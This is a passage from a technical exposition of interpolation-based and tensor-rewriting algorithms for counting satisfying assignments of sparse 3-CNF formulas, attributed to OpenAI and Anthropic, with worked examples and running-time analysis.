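Ideally, the algorithm would cut every edge between groups at every position it uses, but this is impossible for hard formulas. Dias and Lima state the reason as a lemma about the weight of the original variable in its own blend, such as $1-T$ in the first row of the table of blends. This weight is a polynomial in $T$ that equals 1 at $T = 0$, so it can have no more zeros than its degree. The clause loses its original variable exactly at those zeros.

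Let $R$ be the highest degree of any weight. A formula with at most three occurrences of each variable has at most $3n$ occurrences, so the product of all their weights has degree at most $3nR$. Suppose the algorithm uses the values of $H$ and its first $q-1$ derivatives at each of $|X|$ positions. As the next subsections explain, $H$ can also have degree $3nR$, so the total number of values, $q|X|$, must be larger than $3nR$. If more than $q$ occurrences lost their variables at every position, the product of the weights would have more than $q|X|$ zeros, counting repeated ones, which is more than its degree allows. So at some position, at most $q$ occurrences lose their variables. In OpenAI's algorithm, $q$ is a vanishing fraction of $n$, so nearly all the original links survive at that position in some form.

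The remaining links go through *summaries*. A summary is a sum of a group's variables with whole-number coefficients, such as the number of true variables in the group. Clauses in other groups may use the summary but not the group's individual variables.

A small change to the example shows how this works. In the first clause of $F$, replace $z$ by $(1-\tfrac T2)z+\tfrac T2 w$ and keep the other two blends as they were. At $T = 1$ the first clause receives $(z+w)/2$. It still depends on the other group, but only through $s = z+w$, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Once $s$ has a definite value, the groups are independent again:

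| $s$ | Sum over $\{x,y\}$ | Sum over $\{z,w\}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The new curve, $10-3T+\tfrac12T^2$, still passes through 10 at $T = 0$ and has the value $2+2.5+3 = 7.5$ at $T = 1$. The weight of $z$ in the new blend is $\tfrac12$ at $T = 1$, so this occurrence has kept its variable. However, this requires three cases for $s$.

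Summarizing a group of variables by how many are true saves much more when the group is large. A group of 100 variables has $2^{100}$ possible assignments but only 101 possible counts, whereas a group of two has four assignments and three counts.

### The replacement lemma

Let $F$ now be any 3-CNF formula on $n$ variables, each of which occurs at most three times. For every occurrence of a variable $x_v$ in a clause $e$, choose a blend

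$$L_{e,v}(T,x) = \sum_u p_u(T)\,x_u, \qquad L_{e,v}(0,x) = x_v,$$

whose weights $p_u$ are polynomials of degree at most $R$. (Each occurrence has its own weights.) Let $H(T)$ be the counting sum with every $x_v$ in clause $e$ replaced by $L_{e,v}$. The lemma has three parts.

1. At $T = 0$ nothing has changed, so $H(0) = \#F$.
2. $H$ is a polynomial in $T$ of degree at most $3nR$.
3. Suppose that at a position $t$ the variables fall into $r$ groups of at most $2n/r$ variables, and that every clause belongs to one group and depends on other groups only through their summaries. Suppose also that there are at most $2\varepsilon n$ summaries altogether, and that the absolute values of the coefficients in each add up to at most $D$. Then, up to a polynomial factor, computing $H(t)$ takes at most
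$$(2D+1)^{2\varepsilon n}\cdot r\cdot 2^{2n/r}$$
steps.

The first part follows from the condition on the blends at $T = 0$. For the second, no variable in a clause's polynomial, such as $1-(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$, has an exponent above 1. Each blend therefore adds at most $R$ to the degree, so the degree of a clause is at most $R$ times its number of literals. Multiplying the clause polynomials adds their degrees, and the formula contains at most $3n$ literals, so the product has degree at most $3nR$. Summing over all assignments cannot raise the degree.

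The third part is the calculation from the last table on a larger scale. A summary is a whole number between $-D$ and $D$, so it has at most $2D+1$ possible values, and all the summaries together have at most $(2D+1)^{2\varepsilon n}$ combinations. Call one combination $c$. For group $g$, let $Z_g(c)$ be the sum, over those assignments of the group's variables that agree with $c$, of the product of the scores of the group's clauses. With the summaries held at $c$, no clause depends on an individual variable outside its group, so the sum factors:

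$$H(t) = \sum_c\,\prod_{g=1}^{r} Z_g(c).$$

Each $Z_g(c)$ has at most $2^{2n/r}$ terms, which gives the bound. The algorithm can process the combinations one at a time, so it needs little memory.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 variables are split into ten groups of 100, with 30 summaries that each range from 0 to 10. There are $11^{30}$, or about $2^{104}$, combinations of summary values. Each requires ten sums of $2^{100}$ terms, for a total of about $2^{207}$ steps, compared with $2^{1000}$ for exhaustive search. A moderate number of summaries can therefore save a lot of work, although OpenAI's construction reaches comparable savings only for astronomically large formulas.

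The proof does not require the scores to be 0 or 1, and in most positions they are neither. The bound in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* therefore extends beyond satisfiability to products of other polynomial factors, as long as each factor involves a bounded number of variables, has a polynomially bounded degree and is easy to evaluate.

### What goes wrong with too many occurrences

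The second part of the lemma uses the bound on occurrences. In general, the degree of $H$ is at most $R$ times the number of literals in the formula. The preparation keeps this bound at $3nR$. Without it, the formula could have on the order of $n^3$ literals, and the degree could be of order $n^3R$.

A higher degree makes the recovery of $H(0)$ more expensive. With $|X|$ positions, the algorithm needs the value of $H$ and enough derivatives at each to make up about $3nR/|X|$ pieces of information. The derivatives are harder to get than the value, because the split is exact only at $t$ itself, and the old links begin to reappear as soon as $T$ moves. OpenAI's way of computing them goes through sets of at most $q$ variables, and its cost contains the factor

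$$\sum_{j\le q} 2^j\binom nj.$$

This is far below $2^n$ when $q$ is much smaller than $n$, but it rises to $3^n$, which is worse than exhaustive search, when $q = n$. In OpenAI's construction, $R/|X|$ shrinks roughly like $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. If each variable occurs a constant number of times, multiplying the ratio by that constant leaves $q$ well below $n$ once $n$ is large enough. If each variable occurred $\log n$ times, $q$ would exceed $n$.

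### Why good blends are hard to find

The lemma takes the blends and groups as given. OpenAI uses the term *design* for a suitable arrangement of groups and summaries at a position. Dias and Lima regard the construction that keeps all the computational overheads low at once as the main technical part of the proof.

For any choice of what each clause should receive at each of the $|X|$ positions, there is a polynomial blend that passes through those targets and through the original variable at $T = 0$, but its degree can be as high as $|X|$. With $R = |X|$, the number of derivatives per position is about $3n$, and the running time is $3^n$ again. The design only helps if $R$ is much smaller than $|X|$. OpenAI achieves an $R$ of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ with about $\log n/\log\log n$ positions. A polynomial of such low degree cannot pass through arbitrary targets, so the targets at different positions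 have to be chosen together.

Eigenvalues make the difficulty visible in a simple scheme, which serves here as an illustration and is not OpenAI's construction. Replace each variable, in all its clauses, by a mixture of itself and the average of its neighbours:

$$(1-T)\,x_v+\frac Td\sum_{u \text{ next to } v}x_u.$$

For $F$, where $d = 3$, the blends for all four variables are equal at $T = \tfrac34$. The blend for $x$, for example, is $\tfrac14x+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13(y+z+w) = \tfrac14(x+y+z+w)$. All three clauses now depend only on $s$, the number of true variables.

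| $s$ | Assignments with this $s$ | Product of the three scores | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.474 | 1.894 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.670 | 4.020 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.806 | 3.225 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum now has five cases instead of sixteen, and it comes to about 10.14. Being close to 10 doesn't help, because the algorithm needs the exact count. On a complete graph with 100 nodes, the same trick would replace $2^{100}$ cases with 101.

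The position $\tfrac34$ comes from the eigenvalues. The scheme multiplies an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-T+T\lambda/d$, which is zero at

$$T = \frac{d}{d-\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = -1$ and $d = 3$, this is $\tfrac34$. The graph of $F$ has three independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue $-1$, and the replacement removes all three at once, so only one of the four independent linear combinations remains.

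A ring of six nodes is less obliging. Its eigenvalues are $2, 1, 1, -1, -1, -2$, and they give three special positions:

| Eigenvalue | Position | Independent blends left |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ (twice) | $2$ | 4 of 6 |
| $-1$ (twice) | $\tfrac23$ | 4 of 6 |
| $-2$ (once) | $\tfrac12$ | 5 of 6 |

There are more positions than in the complete graph, but each gives a smaller reduction. An $n \times n$ matrix has only $n$ eigenvalues, counting repeats, so the scheme can give large reductions at a few positions or small reductions at many.

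A similar limit applies to more complicated blends. If we choose one occurrence of every variable and write the weights of the $n$ blends as the rows of a matrix, its determinant is a polynomial in $T$ of degree at most $nR$ that equals 1 at $T = 0$. At any position where the number of independent blends falls by $j$, the determinant has a zero of multiplicity at least $j$. The reductions over all positions therefore add up to at most $nR$, an average of at most $nR/|X|$ per position. When $R$ is much smaller than $|X|$, this average is a small fraction of $n$, so almost all the blends remain independent at a typical position.

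A few summaries shared by the whole formula are therefore not enough on their own. In a design, a clause also has unrestricted access to the variables of its own group, and the grouping can differ at each position. This lets the blends stay almost completely independent while the connections between groups go through a small number of summaries.

Treating every formula in this way makes the method slower than necessary on some of them. Dias and Lima prove that the version described here, in which the algorithm scores each clause directly, needs at least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$, on almost all random 3-CNF formulas with a fixed ratio of more than three clauses per variable. With OpenAI's way of evaluating the groups, it needs at least $2^{cn^{1/3}}$ steps even on formulas whose graph is a simple path, although dynamic programming counts their satisfying assignments almost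 at once. Both lower bounds are subexponential, so they do not contradict the upper bound. They do not apply to OpenAI's version with parity checks or to the method in its appendix.

### Why earlier methods did not get this far

Backtracking removes a link by giving a variable a value. Each variable it sets leaves two formulas to handle, and an expander needs a fixed percentage of its variables set before it splits into small parts. The replacement can alter links throughout the formula without creating a new case for each one, because the altered sum doesn't have to be correct, whereas every branch of a backtracking algorithm must be a correct piece of the original problem.

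Local search looks for a single satisfying assignment, so a sum over both satisfying and unsatisfying assignments doesn't help it. The polynomial method is closer to OpenAI's algorithm, but it saves time through fast evaluation rather than by splitting the formula. For systems of polynomial equations modulo 2, algorithms of this type take about $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$ steps for a fixed $\epsilon$, which is still exponential.

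Because these approaches all reached the same running time for k-SAT, Vyas and Williams asked whether that running time might be the best possible. They noted that nobody had a faster algorithm even for formulas with a unique satisfying assignment. Williams had named this conjecture the Super-Strong ETH in a 2015 talk.

Interpolation was not new either, but researchers in this area had often used it to prove that problems are hard rather than to solve them. Radu Curticapean's *block interpolation*, for example, is a framework for proving tight lower bounds on counting problems. Such proofs show that a fast algorithm for one counting problem would supply the values needed to interpolate the answer to another problem believed to be hard. OpenAI's algorithm produces the values itself, by making the formula split at the positions where it needs them. This is the main new ingredient in the interpolation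 algorithm. Polynomials in one parameter, sums over groups and recovery from derivatives were already familiar.

### Anthropic's replacement

Anthropic's algorithm replaces a different part of the sum. Majdoddin describes its core problem as a *clique sum*. In a complete graph with $K$ nodes, every edge carries a string of $\lambda$ bits, and every node has a table that assigns a number to each combination of strings on its edges. Each choice of strings for all the edges picks one entry from every table. The task is to multiply these entries and add up the products over all possible choices. For $K = 3$, the tables are three square matrices, and the sum is the trace of their product (the sum of its diagonal entries).

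A string appears in the tables at both ends of its edge. One can give each end its own copy and multiply by an *equality test*, which is 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they do not. For single bits $a$ and $b$, the test has the form

$$[a=b] = \tfrac12\bigl(1+(-1)^a(-1)^b\bigr).$$

Each of the two terms is a function of $a$ times a function of $b$, so it no longer links the two ends. This alone doesn't reduce the work, because each bit has as many terms as it has possible values. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the equality tests on a whole set of edges together. The result is a sum of smaller network calculations with plus and minus signs, and the algorithm can do each calculation in whichever order takes the least computation.

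Rewriting first saves time at four nodes, where the complete graph has six edges. With $N = 2^\lambda$ possible strings per edge, trying every combination takes about $N^6$ steps. Majdoddin shows that a *contraction tree*, which combines the tables two at a time in a fixed order, needs at least $N^4$. One round of rewriting reduces the number of steps to about $N^{3.93}$ with current matrix multiplication methods, or to $N^{23/6}$, about $N^{3.83}$, if multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices takes only about $N^2$ steps. The gain from one round is small, and the subexponential bound comes from repeating the rewriting on larger and larger graphs.

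The signed terms, unlike OpenAI's blends, add up exactly to the original quantity, so Anthropic's algorithm has no curve to reconstruct at this stage. OpenAI's interpolation algorithm has to recover $\#F$ from altered sums and their derivatives alone.

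## Recovering the exact count by interpolation

Interpolation reconstructs a polynomial from some of its values. A polynomial of degree at most $d$ has $d+1$ coefficients, and its values at any $d+1$ different points determine all of them.

Recovering a quotient of two polynomials requires more values, because the denominator has unknown coefficients too. Suppose the numerator $P$ has degree at most $a$ and the denominator $Q$ has degree at most $b$. Multiplying both by the same nonzero number doesn't change the quotient, so if $Q(0)$ is not zero, we can scale them so that $Q(0) = 1$. That leaves $a+1$ unknown coefficients in $P$ and $b$ in $Q$, so we generally need $a+b+1$ values.

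For two linear polynomials this means three values. Take the values 1, $\tfrac32$ and $\tfrac53$ at $t = 0$, 1 and 2, write the quotient as $(\alpha+\beta t)/(1+\gamma t)$, and multiply out the denominators:

$$\alpha = 1, \qquad \alpha+\beta = \tfrac32(1+\gamma), \qquad \alpha+2\beta = \tfrac53(1+2\gamma).$$

The only solution is $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, so the quotient is $(1+2t)/(1+t)$, which equals $\tfrac74$ at $t = 3$. The quadratic polynomial through the same three values equals $\tfrac32$ there. Recovering the function from these values therefore requires knowing what kind of function it is and how high its degrees can be.

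Given the degrees, two different quotients cannot fit the same $a+b+1$ values. If $P/Q$ and $P^*/Q^*$ agree at that many points, then $PQ^*-P^*Q$ is zero at all of them. This polynomial has degree at most $a+b$, so it is zero everywhere and the quotients are equal.

Sometimes no quotient fits all the values. For the values 1, 1 and 2, the equations give $1-\tfrac t2$ as both numerator and denominator. The quotient is then 1 everywhere except at $t = 2$, where it is $0/0$ instead of 2. The third equation holds only because both of its sides are zero.

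Knowing the denominator in advance avoids this problem. In the first example, multiplying the values by $1+t$ gives 1, 3 and 5. These lie on the line $1+2t$, and two of them are enough to find the line.

### The polynomial and the points

The abstract of Kintali's simplified proof, which Cook quotes, calls the last step "rational interpolation" without defining the term. The term usually means recovering quotients, as above. According to Dias and Lima, however, the interpolation algorithm in OpenAI's main text recovers a polynomial. The rational parts of that algorithm are numbers, namely the positions and the coefficients of the weights in the blends.

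The polynomial is the altered counting sum $H(T)$, whose degree is at most $3nR$. The algorithm evaluates it at the nonzero positions in $X$, where the formula splits, and recovers the count at $T = 0$ by interpolation. No denominator depends on $T$, so a zero denominator like the one in the last example cannot occur.

Reconstructing a polynomial from its values and derivatives is called *Hermite interpolation*. Given the value and the first $q-1$ derivatives of $H$ at each position in $X$, the condition $q|X| > 3nR$ from the previous section is enough to determine $H$. If two polynomials of degree below $q|X|$ agree in all these values and derivatives, their difference is divisible by $(T-t)^q$ for every $t$ in $X$. The product of these factors has degree $q|X|$, so the difference must be zero.

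The example formula $F$ had $H(T) = 10-5T+T^2$ with the first set of blends. Suppose we know only that the degree is at most 2, and that at $T = 1$ the value is 6, the first derivative is $-3$ and the second derivative is 2. One position is then enough:

$$H(0) = H(1)-H'(1)+\tfrac12H''(1) = 6+3+1 = 10.$$

With two positions, 1 and 2, the values and first derivatives determine any polynomial of degree up to 3. The rule for its value at zero is

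$$H(0) = 5H(2)-4H(1)-4H'(1)-2H'(2).$$

For $F$ this gives $20-24+12+2 = 10$. The weights 5, $-4$, $-4$ and $-2$ depend on the positions and on the number of derivatives, but not on the formula. Computing such weights involves dividing by the positions and by the differences between them, none of which is zero because the positions are distinct and nonzero.

Dias and Lima checked by computer that interpolating the altered sums gives the correct count. They took 30 random 3-CNF formulas with four to seven variables, altered them with random blends, computed $H$ by exhaustive search at one more position than the degree bound, and interpolated. All 30 results matched the true counts. In one instance with seven variables, 12,039 of the 12,800 clause scores were neither 0 nor 1, so the intermediate sums had no meaning as counts. The experiment tests only the recovery, not the speed, since exhaustive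 search at every position saves no time.

### Few positions or few derivatives

The condition $q|X| > 3nR$ can be met by using more positions or by taking more derivatives at each. With a single position, the algorithm would need more than $3nR$ derivatives. This exceeds $n$, and the method for computing them would be slower than exhaustive search. Without derivatives, the algorithm would need more than $3nR$ positions, and the blends would have to make the formula split at all of them although their own degree is only $R$. By the argument about zeros in the previous section, at some position at most one occurrence would lose its original variable, and the summaries would have to carry practically all the links between groups.

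The compromise in OpenAI's design makes $q$ about

$$\frac{3nR}{|X|} \approx \frac{3n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

For example, if $n = 10^{10000}$ and we ignore any further constant factors, there are about 2,300 positions, the blends have degree about 150, and $q$ is about 20% of $n$. This percentage falls slowly towards zero as $n$ grows.

Hermite interpolation works for every polynomial of degree at most $3nR$, but $H$ has a specific form, a sum of products of clause scores. A recovery rule that used this form might need less information. Dias and Lima list this as one of the changes that could take the interpolation method beyond the limits they prove for it.

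### How to get the derivatives

Derivatives are a problem because the old links come back as soon as $T$ moves away from $t$. In the example, the first clause has $x$ as an input in place of $z$ at $T = 1$. At $T = 1+s$, that input is $x+s(x-z)$, which depends on $z$, and $z$ is in the other group.

Dias and Lima show that it doesn't help to use blends that keep the groups apart on a whole interval around $t$. The conditions on the blends are polynomial equations in $T$, and a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so the same separation would have to hold at $T = 0$. There the blends are the original variables, and every variable that a clause takes from another group would need its own summary.

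The way out is that low derivatives involve only a few of the returning variables at a time. For the first derivative, we can let one input move while the others stay where they are at $T = 1$, then add up the results:

| Clause whose input moves | Rate of change of the input | Contribution to $H'(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x \lor y \lor z$ | $x-z$ | $-1$ |
| $\neg x \lor y \lor w$ | $y-w$ | $-2$ |
| $\neg y \lor \neg z \lor w$ | $z-y$ | $0$ |

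In the first row, the clause's score changes only if $x = y = 0$ and $z = 1$, and then at a rate of $-1$. The clause $\neg z \lor w$ must also be true, so $w = 1$ is the only possibility, which gives $-1$. Once $z$ is fixed, the two groups are independent again.

OpenAI's algorithm does this systematically by inclusion–exclusion over sets of at most $q$ variables, as Dias and Lima report. The following version has the cost they give. Write the blend near $t$ as its value at $t$ plus a moving part,

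$$L(t+s,x) = L(t,x)+s\,M(s,x),$$

and, for the moment, give the moving parts a separate assignment $y$ in place of $x$. Let $G_j(x,y)$ be the coefficient of $s^j$ in the product of all the clause scores. Every variable from $y$ comes with at least one factor of $s$, so $G_j$ has degree at most $j$ in $y$. That makes its values for assignments $y$ with at most $j$ ones sufficient to determine it. Setting $y = x$ again gives

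$$\sum_x G_j(x,x) = \sum_{|S|\le j}\ \sum_{U\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|U|}\sum_{x=1\text{ on }S}G_j(x,1_U),$$

where $1_U$ is the assignment that sets the variables in $U$ to 1 and all others to 0. The left side is the $j$-th derivative of $H$ at $t$ divided by $j!$, which is all that interpolation needs. In the innermost sum on the right, the moving parts are fixed numbers. The only variables left are those in $L(t,x)$, so the formula splits exactly as it does at $t$.

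Each set $S$ of $j$ variables has $2^j$ subsets $U$, so sets of up to $q$ variables give $\sum_{j\le q}2^j\binom nj$ innermost sums. This is the running-time factor from the previous section. For 1,000 variables, it is about $2^{88}$ if $q = 10$ and $2^{332}$ if $q = 50$, and it passes $2^{1000}$, the number of assignments, when $q$ is around 230. For large $n$, once $q$ exceeds about 23% of $n$, computing the derivatives alone takes longer than trying every assignment.

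In OpenAI's version with parity checks, the variables have $n$ times a power of $\log n$ occurrences in total, so that version cannot rely on the limit of three occurrences per variable to keep $q$ small. Instead, it multiplies the factors in arithmetic that drops every term divisible by a high power of two. According to Dias and Lima, the recovery then has to be exact only up to a degree of order $nR$.

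### Exact arithmetic

To decide satisfiability, the algorithm must distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1, but with 100 variables the count can be as high as about $10^{30}$. An error that is tiny on that scale is enough to make the answer wrong. Interpolation also magnifies errors. In the rule with positions 1 and 2, an error of 0.1 in $H(2)$ changes the result by 0.5.

The effect gets much worse as the number of positions grows. If a polynomial of degree at most 99 is known at $T = 1, 2, \dots, 100$, its value at zero is

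$$H(0) = \sum_{i=1}^{100}(-1)^{i+1}\binom{100}{i}H(i).$$

The largest weight is about $10^{29}$. Large positive and negative terms cancel to leave the answer. An error of $10^{-29}$ in the value at $T = 50$ changes the result by about 1. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits, which is far too few for this calculation.

Calculating with exact fractions avoids rounding errors. An approximation with an error below $\tfrac12$ would in principle also be enough, since the count is a whole number and we could round to it. But the calculation would need enough extra digits to make up for the large weights, and we would have to prove that it had them.

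By a rough estimate, the exact fractions never grow to exponentially many digits, so adding and multiplying them does not itself take exponential time. Suppose that at one position all the weights in the blends have a common denominator of at most $B$ bits, and that the blends are no larger than $2^B$. The formula contains at most $3n$ literals, so the numerator and denominator of a product of all the clause scores each have at most about $3nB$ bits, plus a small multiple of $n$. Summing $2^n$ such products adds only about $n$ bits to the numerator.

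For $n = 1{,}000$ and $B = 100$, this comes to around 300,000 bits, or less than 40 kilobytes. The derivatives and interpolation weights make the numbers longer, but still only polynomially if the positions are short fractions, because each involves polynomially many multiplications by short numbers. The algorithm does not use repeated squaring, which would make the numbers too long by doubling the number of digits at each step.

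### Working with remainders

The method in OpenAI's appendix keeps the numbers short in another way. According to Dias and Lima, it recovers the value at zero only *modulo* $2^p$, that is, as the remainder after division by $2^p$. This can still give the exact count, because a count on $n$ variables is at most $2^n$ and so equals its remainder modulo $2^{n+1}$.

Remainders can also reduce the number of values needed to recover the count. Interpolating the polynomial $10-5T+T^2$ takes three values, but its constant term, which is the count, can be found from one. The coefficients are whole numbers, so at $T = 32$ every term except the constant is divisible by 32. The polynomial's value there is 874, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 32. With four variables the count is at most 16, so it must be 10.

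This isn't a shortcut by itself. At $T = 32$, each blend in the example differs from its original variable by a multiple of 32, so the formula still has all its original links modulo 32. The example does show that a position divisible by a high power of two gives a different kind of information from an odd one. In OpenAI's appendix, the number of derivatives taken at a position depends on how many times 2 divides it. The method also requires the polynomial to satisfy certain divisibility conditions, whereas ordinary Hermite interpolation works for any polynomial of low enough degree.

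Dividing by 2 loses one bit of information when a number is known only modulo a power of two. For example, if $2a$ leaves a remainder of 6 on division by 16, then $a$ leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 8, so modulo 16 it could be 3 or 11. An algorithm that has to halve numbers therefore needs to start with extra bits.

### One evaluation at a time

The interpolation uses only about $3nR$ values and derivatives, each of polynomial length, so the algorithm could store them all. It doesn't have to, because the count is a weighted sum of these items with weights known in advance. The algorithm can compute each item in turn, multiply it by its weight, add the result to a running total and discard the item.

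Calculating a single derivative involves exponentially many parts, and storing them all at once would take too much memory. The algorithm instead goes through the pairs of sets $S$ and $U$ in order, and for each pair through the summary values and the assignments of each group, storing only its place in each loop and a few partial sums and products. Dynamic programming has to keep tables in memory that can be exponentially large.

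### Interpolation in earlier work on counting

Counting through polynomial identities goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1979 work on the permanent, a sum over all ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a matrix. In hardness proofs, the values for the interpolation usually come from running the supposedly fast program on modified inputs, each of which simulates a different point.

For statements about exponential time, the changed inputs must not be much larger than the original. Simulating more points requires larger additions to the input, which can lose a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Curticapean's block interpolation avoids this by dividing the places where the parameter occurs into blocks of some constant size $d$ and giving each block its own parameter. The polynomial then has degree at most $d$ in each parameter, so $d+1$ settings per block are enough. With $N$ places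 there are $(d+1)^{N/d}$ combinations of settings, or about $2^{0.067N}$ for $d = 100$. Increasing $d$ makes the exponent as small a fraction of $N$ as the proof requires.

Block interpolation uses very many evaluations, on inputs that stay small. OpenAI's interpolation algorithm uses one parameter and very few positions, and gets the remaining information it needs from derivatives. A hardness proof normally treats the program that supplies the values as a black box that returns only values. OpenAI's algorithm computes the sums itself, so it can also compute their derivatives by fixing individual variables inside them.

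## Adding up the running time

The algorithm runs loops inside one another. It goes through the sparse formulas, for each formula through the values and derivatives that the interpolation needs, and for each of these through a large number of assignments and other choices. The running times of nested loops multiply, so the total is

$$\text{(number of formulas)} \times \text{(evaluations per formula)} \times \text{(cost of one evaluation)}.$$

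Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so a polynomial factor such as $n^5$ adds only $5\log_2 n$ to the exponent, which is negligible next to $n$. The number of evaluations is polynomial, since a formula with $N$ variables after copying needs only about $3NR$ values and derivatives. We therefore only need to add the exponents for the number of formulas and the time per evaluation.

### The simple version, with a fixed epsilon

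Call everything after sparsification and copying the core algorithm. Suppose it takes time $2^{g(N)}$ on a formula with $N$ variables that each occur at most three times, where $g$ never decreases and $g(N)/N$ tends to zero. For 3-SAT, the argument then makes its choices in this order:

1. Fix any $\varepsilon > 0$.
2. The sparsification lemma supplies the constant $C = C(3,\varepsilon)$. There are at most $2^{\varepsilon n}$ formulas with at most $Cn$ clauses each, so after copying, each has at most $An$ variables, where $A = 3C$.
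3. Since $g(N)/N$ tends to zero, it eventually stays below $\varepsilon/A$. Take $n$ large enough that $g(An) \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{A}\cdot An = \varepsilon n$.

The total is at most $2^{\varepsilon n}\cdot 2^{\varepsilon n} = 2^{2\varepsilon n}$, up to a polynomial factor. For a given $c$, choosing $\varepsilon$ smaller than $c/2$ brings the total below $2^{cn}$.

Step 3 needs a subexponential core algorithm. A running time of $2^{N/1{,}000{,}000}$ would be far faster than exhaustive search on formulas with few occurrences, but $A$ can be in the trillions, and on $An$ variables it would be slower than exhaustive search on the original $n$.

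The order matters because $C$ depends on $\varepsilon$, and the required size of $n$ depends on both. If we fix $n$ first and then lower $\varepsilon$, there are fewer formulas, but the bound on their size grows until the core algorithm is no longer guaranteed to save time. The argument therefore gives a separate threshold for $n$ for each $\varepsilon$ rather than one that works for all of them, which is enough to refute ETH.

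Fixing $\varepsilon$ is not enough for more precise bounds, because the total bound then never falls below $2^{\varepsilon n}$, however fast the core algorithm is. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) points out that this sparsification overhead is harmless for ETH but too large for hypotheses about running times such as $2^{o(n/(\log n)^c)}$. The paper therefore measures the size of a formula by its variables and clauses together, so it doesn't need to sparsify.

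### Letting epsilon shrink with n

A single subexponential bound requires an $\varepsilon$ that depends on $n$. The branching procedure has a threshold $M$, which plays the role of $1/\varepsilon$. For 3-CNF formulas it produces $2^{O(n\log M/M)}$ formulas with $O(M^2n)$ clauses each. Put $N = O(M^2n)$ into the interpolation algorithm's exponent, $N(\log\log N)^2/\sqrt{\log N}$. As long as $M$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, the total exponent, as a fraction of $n$, is on the order of

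$$\frac{\log M}{M} + \frac{M^2(\log\log n)^2}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

The first term falls as $M$ grows and the second rises. Ignoring the $\log M$ and $\log\log n$ factors, they are equal when $M^3 = \sqrt{\log n}$. If $\sqrt{\log n}$ is a million, for example, $M = 100$ makes both terms $1/100$. The core algorithm on its own would divide the exponent by a million, but with sparsification and copying the exponent is divided by only about fifty.

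For general $k$, each variable has on the order of $M^{k-1}$ occurrences after sparsification, and the balance is at $M = (\log n)^{1/(2k)}$. This explains the $2k$-th root in Dias and Lima's bound for the version with sparsification and copies, although their bound has more factors of $\log\log n$ than this rough calculation.

### The cost of one evaluation

At each position, the interpolation algorithm runs three nested loops, over sets of variables for the derivatives, the values of the summaries, and the assignments of a group. Dias and Lima give the parameters of OpenAI's design, which let us work out each exponent. Up to constant factors, there are $r = \sqrt{\log N}/(\log\log N)^2$ groups and $|X| = \log N/\log\log N$ positions, and the blends have degree $R = \sqrt{\log N}$.

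- **Derivatives.** The algorithm goes through sets of at most $q \approx 3NR/|X|$ variables, which is about $3N\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N}$. The number of sets, with their subsets, is at most $(2eN/q)^q$. Each of the $q$ variables therefore contributes about $\log_2(N/q)$ to the exponent, or roughly half of $\log_2\log N$. The exponent is on the order of $N(\log\log N)^2/\sqrt{\log N}$.
- **Summaries.** There are about $2N/(r\log N)$ of them. The absolute values of a summary's coefficients add up to at most $(2N)^{1/128}$, so writing down its value takes a small fraction of $\log N$ bits. The two factors of $\log N$ cancel, and the exponent is a small multiple of $N/r$.
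- **Groups.** A group has at most $2N/r$ variables, so going through its assignments has an exponent of $2N/r$, which is on the order of $N(\log\log N)^2/\sqrt{\log N}$.

All three exponents have the same order, and so does their sum. This gives the core algorithm a running time of

$$2^{O(N(\log\log N)^2/\sqrt{\log N})}.$$

The algorithm uses no recursion, and the square root seems to come from balancing the time spent on the derivatives against the time spent on the groups. If we ignore factors of $\log\log N$, $R$ and $r$ are the same size and $|X|$ is about $\log N$, so the derivatives take a fraction $r/\log N$ of $N$ and the groups take a fraction $1/r$. The product of these fractions is $1/\log N$ for every $r$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $r = \sqrt{\log N}$.

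Suppose $\log N$ is a million. With 1,000 groups, both fractions are $0.001$. With 100 groups, the fraction for the derivatives falls to $0.0001$, but the fraction for the groups rises to $0.01$, so the sum is about five times as large. This explanation assumes that the degree of the blends must grow in proportion to the number of groups. I inferred that from OpenAI's parameters, which are consistent with it.

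### Anthropic's recursion

In Anthropic's algorithm, the square root builds up over many levels. The core problem is the clique sum, in which every pair of $K$ nodes shares a string of $\lambda$ bits. There are about $K^2/2$ pairs, so trying every combination takes $2^{K^2\lambda/2}$ steps. Majdoddin writes the running time of a better method as $2^{eK^2\lambda}$ and tracks how $e$ falls from $\tfrac12$.

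One level of the recursion arranges $g^2$ nodes in a $g \times g$ grid, where almost every pair of nodes forms a diagonal of some rectangle. Merging each row into a single node leaves $g$ nodes, and so does merging each column. In either case, both diagonals of a rectangle still connect two different nodes and together carry $2\lambda$ bits, so the two ways of merging give a total of $4\lambda$ bits per rectangle.

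Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the equality tests on the two diagonals as a sum of *pieces*. For any piece, the bits needed after merging rows and the bits needed after merging columns add up to only about $2\sqrt2\,\lambda$, instead of $4\lambda$. For each choice of pieces across the grid, the algorithm merges in whichever direction needs fewer bits, which is at most half of the combined total. The number of shared bits therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Each rectangle has only polynomially many pieces in $\lambda$, so summing over all the choices adds on the order of $\log\lambda$ per rectangle to the exponent, which is small compared with the reduction when the strings are long.

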